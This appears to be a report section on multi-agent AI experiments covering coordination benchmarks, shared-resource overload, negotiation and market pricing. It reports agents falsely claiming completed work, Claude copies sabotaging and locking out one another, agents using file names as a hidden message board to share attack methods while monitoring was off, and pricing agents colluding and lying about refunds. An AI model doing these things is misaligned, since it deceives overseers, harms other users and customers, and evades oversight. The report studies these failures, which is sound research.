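Agents with compatible goals can still get in each other's way, as Alice's and Bob's coding agents did. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) measures how often this happens, using 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program, each working on its own virtual machine. They can exchange messages but cannot see each other's code. The features often affect the same lines, but the experimenters wrote a joint solution for each set of features to prove that they are compatible. A pair of agents succeeds if software can merge their changes and the result passes the tests for both features.

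For comparison, one agent tried to build both features alone. GPT-5 succeeded in 48% of tasks alone and 28% in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 47% alone and 26% in pairs. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. The single agent had a great advantage because it could see all its own changes. The comparison therefore shows how much dividing the work lowered success under these conditions, and the drop might be smaller if the agents shared access to the code.

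Messages did not significantly raise the success rate, although some models used up to a fifth of their actions on them. Messages reduced the number of changes that software could not merge, but two sets of changes can merge cleanly and still rest on incompatible assumptions. In one case, an agent promised to insert a check at particular lines and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged program. The agent's partner could not have found this out before the merge.

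Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, one agent did not account for work its partner had announced. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. Successful pairs tended to make precise agreements, such as naming the lines each would edit and both confirming the division.

Most of these failures are miscoordination. They would not show up in a test that measured only an agent's willingness to help, or in one that measured how well it codes alone.

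### How wording and partners change the result

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes stories. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. Each story has the payoffs of a simple two-player game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt. The same model answers for both sides in separate conversations, and the pair of answers counts as a success if it gives the two sides the highest possible total payoff. This total excludes everyone else the decision would affect.

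The models succeeded in 61% of the stories. In the Prisoner's Dilemmas, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The average was 77% in chicken and 57% in stag hunts, even though mutual cooperation is stable in that last game.

Changes in presentation had large effects. When the experimenters added numerical payoffs to the stories, success in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models chose mutual defection in 91% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.5 went from almost always cooperating to almost never doing so. This agrees with Tewolde's results for one-round games.

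In pure coordination games, the models matched their choices about 85% of the time when the payoffs were explicit. Shuffling the options lowered this by about 10 percentage points, because many models had been picking the first option listed. That strategy may not work between agents run by different operators, since they may not see the options in the same order.

An agent's success also depends on its partner. Cobben and colleagues combined the answers of different models to calculate how mixed pairs would have done. Success fell from 63% to 57% on average, and from 88% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate of mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma dropped by 44 percentage points because many of its partners defected. The prompts did not identify the other player, so the calculation shows what happens when models with fixed habits meet, but not how a model would adapt to a stranger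 after seeing it defect.

### Similar averages from different rules

Comparing agents with people is another way to check what an average means. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people had played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbours. An agent earned 7 points from a neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if only the agent defected, and nothing if the neighbour defected. The prompts called the choices "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise.

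The researchers tested nine open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and chose Llama 4 for closer study because its average cooperation rate was closest to that of people. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. In the 625-player network, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the agents in 29%.

Individual behaviour differed much more than the averages did. Cooperation rates varied less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 7 points compared with 17 among the people. People cooperated more when more of their neighbours had just cooperated, whereas agents that had just defected in this network cooperated less. Because the researchers picked the model for its similar average, the match in averages is weak evidence that it behaves like people, and the difference in how the players responded to their neighbours is more informative.

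An operator may find that a population with a reassuring average reacts badly to a change. For example, if some agents defect because their neighbours cooperate, adding a few very cooperative agents could help less than the average suggests.

### Designing a test

A useful test varies the conditions that changed behaviour in these experiments. The plan below would suit an agent that shares the battery described earlier.

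| What to vary | Example settings | What a change in behaviour would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The original values, and the same values multiplied by 10 and 100 | The agent responds to the size of the numbers as well as to the incentives |
| Wording | A realistic story, the same story with payoffs, bare numbers, and neutral labels | Cooperation depends on how the operator describes the situation |
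| Order of options | Modest draw first, heavy draw first | The agent favours a position on the list |
| Partner | A copy, two unfamiliar models, and programs that always cooperate, always defect, or defect only on the most valuable night | The agent exploits cooperators, can itself be exploited, or works well only with copies |
| End of the arrangement | Unknown, a stated chance of another night, or a fixed date | Cooperation depends on expected retaliation |

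These settings produce 3 × 4 × 2 × 6 × 3 = 432 combinations, so playing each one ten times would take 4,320 games. A tester who cannot run that many can draw combinations at random, which still covers every condition without testing every combination.

Li and Shirado told their agents only that future interactions were uncertain, to prevent a rush to defect in the final round. But an operator whose contract has an end date needs to test what happens when the agent knows it. A tester can also check the threshold of 0.5 calculated for the battery by comparing how often an agent cooperates when the chance of another night is 0.3 and when it is 0.7. An agent that cooperates equally often at both may be cooperating for reasons unrelated to the future.

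Baselines make the scores interpretable. A simple program that follows the best policy shows how high a score was achievable, and a single agent doing all the work shows how much dividing the work lowers the score. Automating one side of the exchange helps separate ability from willingness. The tester should define a failure before running the test, then report the worst condition along with the average, because an agent that cooperates 95% of the time overall may fail almost every time in the condition that matches its deployment.

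### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent passes 300 independent test runs without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

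If an agent cooperates in all n test runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 such runs the limit is 1%, so an agent that handles 10,000 interactions a day could still fail 100 times daily. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that they represent the situations the agent will meet in use. Repeating the same prompt does little to make the runs independent. When Cobben and colleagues gave 13 models each of 278 stories five times, 92% of the outcomes matched the most common one for that model and story. Most repeats therefore added little information about how the model would handle a different story.

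Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 situations repeated ten times each. If the agent always does the same thing in a given situation, there are really only 30 observations, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%, or 950 failures a day. In less extreme cases, a standard approximation for the effective number of runs is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of repeats per situation and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, and the limit is roughly 5%. New situations are therefore worth much more than new repeats.

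A similar problem arises when copies of one model play in the same game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of o1-preview, in which seven copies made 105 contribution decisions over 15 rounds. The copies had the same training and reacted to one another's choices, so the run is closer to one observation than to 105.

The same dependence also matters after testing. If 10,000 agents each fail independently on 1% of days, usually between 80 and 120 will fail each day. If they all run on one model and some situation makes every copy fail, there may be no failures for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. This is far more dangerous, even though the average is the same, and a short test would probably miss it. Adding a second agent as a backup also helps less. Two independent agents that each fail in 1% of cases will both fail in 1 in 10,000, but two copies with identical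 weaknesses may both fail in 1 in 100.

More runs cannot correct for unrepresentative situations. GPT-5.1 wrote all the stories in GT-HarmBench, so even a very precise score measures behaviour only in the kind of story GPT-5.1 writes. A hostile partner can also search for the rare situation in which an agent fails and then create it repeatedly, so the rate from random testing is weak evidence of how the agent will behave with such a partner.

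### The dispute over toy games

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, argues that more experiments with games like the Prisoner's Dilemma are unlikely to help predict how advanced agents will behave. Simple games leave out most of what matters in real use, but in complex ones it is hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models also react strongly to irrelevant details of wording, have probably read about the classic games in training, and may behave differently if they recognise an experiment as a test.

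Tilli adds that an agent may cooperate only because it lacks the strategic skill to see how it could gain by defecting. Its record of cooperation would then be falsely reassuring, since a more capable successor might defect.

The evidence supports much of this. Claude Opus 4.5 reversed its behaviour when the story was removed, which is a clear example of a model depending on wording. It is harder to assess whether models recognise that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues found signs of this in only 0.34% of the reasoning they sampled from ten models, but a model could recognise a test without writing that it had. The worry that models are poor strategists seems weaker for recent ones. In the same study, GPT-5.1 identified the type of game correctly 97% of the time and its equilibria 84% of the time, so it often cooperated in games whose incentives it could describe.

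Tilli proposes studying the properties that make agents cooperate or fail. Researchers would measure how far an agent has a given property, using many different tasks, and separately establish how that property affects interactions. The suggested properties fall into five groups:

- **Motivation:** for example, whether the agent will bear a cost to help others, or prefers to end up ahead of them.
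- **Understanding of itself and others:** whether it can predict a partner's actions and judge whom to trust.
- **Communication and commitment:** whether it keeps promises when doing so is costly, and whether it deceives or threatens.
- **Response to norms:** whether it recognises and follows rules, and whether it penalises those who break them.
- **Strategy:** whether it pursues goals consistently, finds outcomes that benefit everyone, and resists exploitation.

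For each property, what an agent can do may differ from what it tends to do; for example, it may be able to deceive but rarely do so. A property such as keeping promises could be tested in coding, purchasing and scheduling tasks that do not resemble a famous game. Consistent results across these tasks would be better evidence than a high score in one dilemma.

Tilli acknowledges that if researchers define a property badly or overlook an important one, their measurements may not predict what happens when agents meet. Tilli therefore still sees a role for games in testing these predictions.

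Games are well suited to that role because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can change one thing at a time. They also reveal failures with little effort. Yadav and colleagues removed communication costs and competing incentives from their game, and expect agents to do worse where those are present. A failure under such favourable conditions is therefore worth investigating, but success gives little assurance about harder ones. Wrong predictions can also be useful. If GPT-5-mini's main problem had been unwillingness, payment should have helped it more than instructions did. Instructions helped more, which is a reason to examine how the experiment measured unwillingness before relying on that measure elsewhere.

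## Agents sharing computing systems and power supplies

In the games described so far, agents could make only the moves the experimenter allowed. Agents that share a computer system can also interfere with one another directly, for example by changing files or cutting off another agent's access. Tests on a shared system can therefore reveal behaviour that was not among the options in those games.

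### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment with several Claude models. In each four-hour episode, three copies of one model worked on separate virtual machines. Each had to convert the same Python program, held on a fourth machine, into a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), so they could not all succeed. None knew at the start that the others existed. The experimenters ran 120 episodes with each model.

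All the models soon took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. They cut off each other's access, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised the code that did so.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These two models settled about 60% of their runs by force, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage*, which quotes Business Insider. Dozens of their runs were still unresolved after four hours, while Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

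To reach a truce, the agents had to recognise that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Anthropic suspects that this depends on how consistently a model considers what others want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often failed to do so and kept escalating. In many successful runs, agents left written apologies in the shared files, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to intervene. The experiment cannot show whether the newer models did better because they had more foresight or because their training had rewarded cooperation.

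The newer models could also use force more quickly. In some runs, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 first locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. An agent that is good at controlling a computer can exclude its rivals before it finds out why they are interfering. These runs count as truces in the 98% figure, even though one agent had already taken over the system. An operator who repeats the test should record the most harmful action in each run as well as the ending.

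In several of the Mythos 5 truces, the agents agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent's reasoning shows that it expected to win and wanted to avoid appearing to choose favourable measures. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. The contest resembles the lottery that Fearon discusses for prizes that cannot be divided, and the losers honoured the outcome, which is the hard part in theory. But *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that two of the three users lost what they had asked for, and a test that scored every truce as a success would miss this.

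The experimenters created the conflict and gave every agent administrator rights, so the results show how such a conflict can develop but not how often one occurs. Agents with narrower rights could not have locked one another out. All 120 episodes repeated the same situation, and each group consisted of copies of a single Claude model. Mythos 5 and another company's agent could reach truces much less often.

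### Crowded queues and divided work

Agents can obstruct one another even when their instructions are compatible. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly started programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

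Agents that share computing systems and power supplies face the same incentives as in the shared-resource problem described earlier, with congestion as the shared harm. The commentary therefore recommends that the system itself enforce request limits and waiting times.

A larger experiment tested whether agents could share the work on one piece of software. Groups of 10 to 80 copies of a model had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a message forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the group could merge into the main version. Anthropic tracked how many pull requests the groups merged and how much agents worked on the same files.

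For the second measure, the experimenters calculated the share of each file that other agents had written, then averaged this over an agent's files, weighting each file by the agent's own share. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score of zero means the agent never shared a file.

| Model | Proposals merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
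| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few | Some |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | More than the other newer models |

In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they completed few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts by hardly working together. Their high merge rate would look like successful cooperation to anyone who did not check who wrote each file.

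All the games were bad, whichever model built them. Telling the agents which teams to form, or naming one agent chief executive, made little difference. According to the commentary, the title had little effect because the agent could not cancel work or control a budget.

Dividing the work is a sensible way to avoid conflict when the parts are independent, but some tasks are hard to divide. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, at a cost of about $20,000. Progress was easy while each agent could work on a different failed test, but compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was a single large task. According to Anthropic, every agent then hit the same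 bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Communication helped more when agents could use one another's findings without depending on them. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The forum group also used about four times as much computation and could search more widely. In the code that both groups searched, they found flaws about as efficiently as each other. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so an operator would find more by using both methods.

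### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model differ only in the information they have received and the software around them. When these are similar, the copies tend to make the same choice, even if many others are available. In an early version of the game project, 30 agents started at the same time and 18 gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

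Such similarity helps in pure coordination problems, where agents need to match. It is harmful when they need to spread out, as they do when they share a limited supply. A formula in Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, shows how quickly the danger grows. Suppose each of N agents requests one unit of a resource with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ. The variance of total demand is then

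Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The last factor equals 1 when the agents choose independently. With 100 agents, a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 10.9. The table applies the formula to 100 agents that share a system able to supply 60 units, where each agent requests one unit half the time. It uses a bell curve to approximate demand, except in the last row, where either every agent makes a request or none does.

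| Correlation between agents | Average demand | Standard deviation of demand | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 7 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 16.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Each agent, viewed alone, behaves the same way in every row, so testing agents individually would not distinguish the safest system from the most dangerous one. Overloads also grow as correlation rises, with demand reaching 100 in the last row. The same arithmetic applies to trading agents that all sell at once.

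In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes two ways harmful behaviour could become correlated across agents. One agent may pass an idea or method to others, or all of them may encounter the same misleading feature in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository. Anderson concludes that the AI systems monitoring these agents should use different models from the agents, ideally from another model family, because these are less likely to fail in the same situations.

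### Requests for a fixed capacity

Mori and Johnson tested language models on a small version of this problem in February 2026. They did 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each. In each round, three or four agents each decided whether to request one unit from a system that could supply one or two. The agents could not communicate, but they saw total demand in recent rounds. An agent scored a point for requesting when demand stayed within capacity, or for holding back when demand exceeded it. Otherwise it lost a point.

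The benchmark was a program that requests the shared resource at random with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent requests with probability 1/2, and the system overloads in 31.25% of rounds. Smaller language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%.

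These figures look like a plain failure to match a coin toss, but the agents' instructions were to maximise their own scores, and the scoring rule encourages overload. Requesting wins if at most one of the other three agents also requests. Holding back wins only if all three do. If every agent requests with probability p, the two choices are equally good when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

which gives p ≈ 0.65. This is a Nash equilibrium of a single round, and it overloads the system about 57% of the time. The smaller models therefore did roughly as well as self-interested players would. Only the larger models did clearly worse.

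The difference between large and small models is uncertain. The runs also differed in group size, capacity, instructions and method of adding randomness, and most of the models are now old. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload takes at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, each agent contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds on average. Yet the paper assigns 19 of the 20 agents in its four-agent runs with large models to a category that averages only 21%.

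Mori and Johnson's instructions about personality had a larger effect. With three agents and a capacity of one, agents described as cautious overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about as often as random choice would. The rate was 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents that expected recent patterns to continue, and 89% for optimists.

In these personality runs, the optimists overloaded the system by requesting too often. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents that reason alike and so act together, but in these runs they measured little correlation between agents' choices from one round to the next. Three independent agents that each request in 80% of rounds will overload this system 90% of the time. Agents that share a bias can therefore cause a system failure even when their choices are uncorrelated, so an operator should measure both the agents' average demand and the correlation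 between their demands.

Fewer overloads did not always mean better service. About a quarter of all agents requested a unit in only 20% of rounds, and on average their longest stretch without obtaining one lasted 73.5 rounds. Monitoring only for overload would not reveal that these agents' services had stopped. Mori and Johnson suggest letting a language model set the probability of a request and leaving each decision to a random number generator. This breaks the correlation between agents' decisions, but it prevents overload only if the model sets the probability low enough.

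### A shared energy reserve

In that experiment, an overload in one round did not reduce the supply in the next. A reserve that agents can run down is harder to manage, because they must give up some service now to have any later. *Draining the Energy Commons* tested such a reserve in July 2026 with Grok 4.3 and two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Four copies of the same model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds, without knowing how long the run would last. Each agent had a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and needed 10 kWh at night, leaving it 2.75 kWh short and the group 11 kWh short. An agent could store its surplus, contribute some to the reserve, reduce its own demand or draw on the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past choices, but they were told that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone.

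The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full. Each day it gained

rS(1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in the reserve, K its capacity and r the replenishment rate. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty. The experimenters varied r and measured the reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve fell below the half-full level. A gap of zero means that it never fell below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean that it was always empty.

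| Largest possible daily gain | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could replace the 11 kWh they needed and depleted it when it could not. Each figure is an average of ten runs. In the harshest condition, the reserve was effectively empty at the end of at least one night in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The agents then had to take energy from the ordinary grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

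A small reduction in demand would have prevented this. The shortfall in the harshest condition was 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh a round, so each of the four agents needed to use roughly half a kilowatt-hour less, or 5% of its nightly use. In a calculation where one planner chose a policy for all four agents, the reserve stayed at or above its target level.

A second calculation assumed that each agent cared only about its own service. The agents still preserved the reserve when they weighted service in the next round at 95% of service in the current one, but at 90% they depleted it about as much as Grok did. By the earlier reasoning about repeated games, these weights correspond to expecting about 20 and 10 rounds. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the depletion. The models behaved as if they gave the future too little weight, but they may also have misunderstood how the reserve recovers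 or failed to predict one another. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help. In the harshest condition, it reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not improve GPT's or Grok's. The study covered 180 runs, including a check with a faster-recovering reserve and higher demand, in which all three models again ran down the reserve.

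### Negotiation, mediation and a fixed procedure

Agents that can exchange proposals might agree on a compromise before either acts. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, April 2026) compared three ways of reaching a compromise on a simulated local power network with 123 connection points. Two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, made competing proposals for the same two diesel generators and two batteries. One agent wanted to minimise cost by running the generators and discharging the batteries during an evening hour when electricity was expensive. The other wanted to save fuel and charge the batteries in case of an emergency.

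In direct negotiation, the two agents exchanged offers. In mediation, a third agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. The fixed procedure used software to calculate a weighted average:

c = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where xᵢ is agent i's latest proposal. The weight wᵢ is the distance of its opening proposal from the previous compromise divided by the distance of its latest one. An agent that halves this distance gets a weight of 2, while one that doesn't move gets a weight of 1, so flexibility earns influence.

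The experimenters ran each method 20 times on the same simulated hour. They scored each agent's result from 0, the worst possible outcome for its goal, to 1, the best.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Simple average of opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both agents did better under all three methods than under the simple average. Direct negotiation reached efficient outcomes, in which neither agent could do better without the other doing worse, but its results varied widely between trials. Poudel and colleagues found that more structure made outcomes more consistent and spread the compromise more fairly, but also made outcomes somewhat less efficient. The claim about fairness depends on results in individual trials, because the agents' average scores are furthest apart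 under mediation.

A fixed procedure can also guarantee a decision. In one trial, the agents had not agreed after ten rounds because the reserve agent refused to let the batteries discharge, so the software imposed its last weighted average. For a grid that needs a setting every hour, a guaranteed decision may matter more than slightly better average results.

The weighting formula has a weakness that the experiment did not test. An agent that opens with an exaggerated demand and then retreats to its true optimum appears flexible and gains influence. The agents in the experiment had instructions to open with their true optimum, but an agent for a competing operator would have a reason to exaggerate. The cost agent's instructions also warned that it would be left out in future if the negotiations failed, so the high rate of compromise is weak evidence about agents that face no such penalty.

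### From simulations to systems in use

The electricity experiments are much simpler than a working grid. The energy reserve follows a rule borrowed from fisheries, in which the stock grows fastest at half its maximum, but a real battery does not refill itself according to how full it is. A realistic study would also need to model limits on charging speed, network constraints and the chemistry of battery wear. Poudel and colleagues used synthetic demand and price data for a single hour, and Mori and Johnson's systems had at most four users.

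The design of a simulation can also determine how cooperative its agents appear. *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) models 30 households that each choose whether to reduce their electricity use, with the same payoffs as the Prisoner's Dilemma in this report's first table. When language models made this choice directly, they cooperated almost regardless of grid conditions. The researchers therefore used a formula to set each household's basic chance of cooperating and let the language model adjust it by at most 30 percentage points. Cooperation was then 33.3% with structured messages from a coordinator, 27.0% with unstructured messages, and 28.0% with no messages. The gain from structured messages over none amounts to fewer than two households, and its size depends on the formula as well as the language model.

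Work closer to grid control usually gives one operator authority over all the agents. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that plans repairs to a faulty network, tries them on a simulated copy and reverses any that cause new problems. Zhang and colleagues present the system as an exploration rather than a finished product. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites another proposal for assistants that help control-room staff under human supervision. Neither arrangement tests what happens when agents for different companies compete for the same supply.

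Computer systems provide more direct evidence. The compiler project took place on a real shared codebase, and Anthropic reports that behaviour in an actual deployment inspired its migration experiment, though it gives no details. A more serious case began as a test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills and became a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Anderson, agents that should have worked independently used file names in an internal software store as a hidden message board, where they shared methods of attack. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so.

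The incident shows that agents can spread harmful behaviour on systems in use, but it is weak evidence of how often they will. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker safeguards against hacking. Anderson also notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted misbehaving agents as well as encouraging them to continue.

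## Agents in markets: price collusion and simultaneous selling

Competing sellers can coordinate prices without exchanging secret messages, because each can see what the others charge. If one agent raises its price and the others follow, they all earn more at their customers' expense. An agent whose only goal is its operator's profit may learn to do this even if nobody asks it to.

### The collusion index

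Economists compare prices and profits in such markets with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly benchmark is what a single owner of all the firms would choose. The collusion index shows where the sellers' actual profit lies between the two:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 when sellers earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn monopoly profits. Suppose each seller would earn 100 under competition and 180 under monopoly, and actually earns 160. The index is then (160 − 100)/(180 − 100) = 60/80 = 0.75, so the sellers have captured three quarters of the possible gain from colluding.

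The index can be low even when prices are high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers whose costs are 1 per unit. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If all four charge 3.00, more than 90% of customers buy nothing, and each seller earns about 0.03 a round instead of the 0.08 it would earn at the competitive price. The index is then about −0.4, even though the remaining customers pay far more than the monopoly price. Anyone using the index should therefore also report prices.

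The same market shows why collusion needs some support. At the monopoly price each seller earns 0.201 a round. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.60 while the others hold theirs earns 0.355. Under the earlier condition for repeated games, the threat of a permanent return to competition deters this cut if the chance of another round is at least

(0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.082) ≈ 0.56.

### Programs that learned to retaliate

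Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) showed that simple learning programs could find such a threat by themselves. Their programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each program keeps a table that gives a value to every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation is the set of prices from the previous round. After each round it updates the value of the price it chose:

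new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value next round).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the future. With an old value of 50, a last bracket equal to 70, and α = 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 52. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries another at random.

Because the table includes the rival's last price, a program can learn to answer a price cut with a cut of its own. A rival that tries undercutting it then earns more for one round but less for the next several, so the value the rival assigns to undercutting falls. According to Lee, the programs in this experiment settled above the competitive price, punished cuts and then returned to the high price. They could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

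Economists disagree about how widely this result applies. Such programs need long and costly training, and a competitor can exploit them, so firms have had little reason to use them in this form. Some of the high prices may also have a less strategic cause. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin, and by den Boer and others, which found that programs can look collusive because they explored too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Asker and others found that prices can end up competitive when a program also learns from what it would have earned at other prices.

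### Language models with an instruction to make a profit

Language models avoid the first objection because they are trained before they enter the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two of them in almost the same market as Calvano's programs. Each agent set a price in each of 300 rounds and then saw both prices and its own sales. The experimenters instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not tell them how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer. The agents could influence each other only through their prices.

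The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on a few lines of the prompt. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. Garra (2026) notes in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* that agents with the first prompt already understood that lower prices bring more sales. The wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to, and an operator could easily choose the more harmful version without intending harm.

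Fish and colleagues also investigated why prices stayed high. Agents with the profit-focused prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars, but this could have been a by-product of their pricing. To test this, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then chose substantially higher prices. Because only the notes changed, this is stronger evidence of a cause than the agents' explanations alone.

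The price records supported the same conclusion. When one agent lowered its price, the other charged less over the following rounds, and the effect faded gradually. The response was stronger under the prompt that produced higher prices. These experiments mainly used GPT-4, but the researchers found the same overall pattern with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

### Cartels with and without private messages

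In 2026, Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents selling goods that cost each of them 10. Each agent had to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

In theory, extra sellers make collusion harder. If n sellers offer identical goods, each gets 1/n of the monopoly profit by colluding, but a seller that slightly undercuts the others gets nearly all of the monopoly profit for one round. If a price war then reduces profits to zero, collusion is stable only when the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Private messages do not change it, but they let the group settle on a price without lengthy trial and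 error.

When the experimenters removed every direct channel between the agents, the agents used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs and identical goods would also match, at a price close to cost. Distinguishing collusion from competition therefore requires checking the margin over cost.

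Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, runs a more elaborate test called Vending-Bench Arena. Several agents each run a vending machine at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the later models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also fixed prices, and each of the three models lied about paying refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

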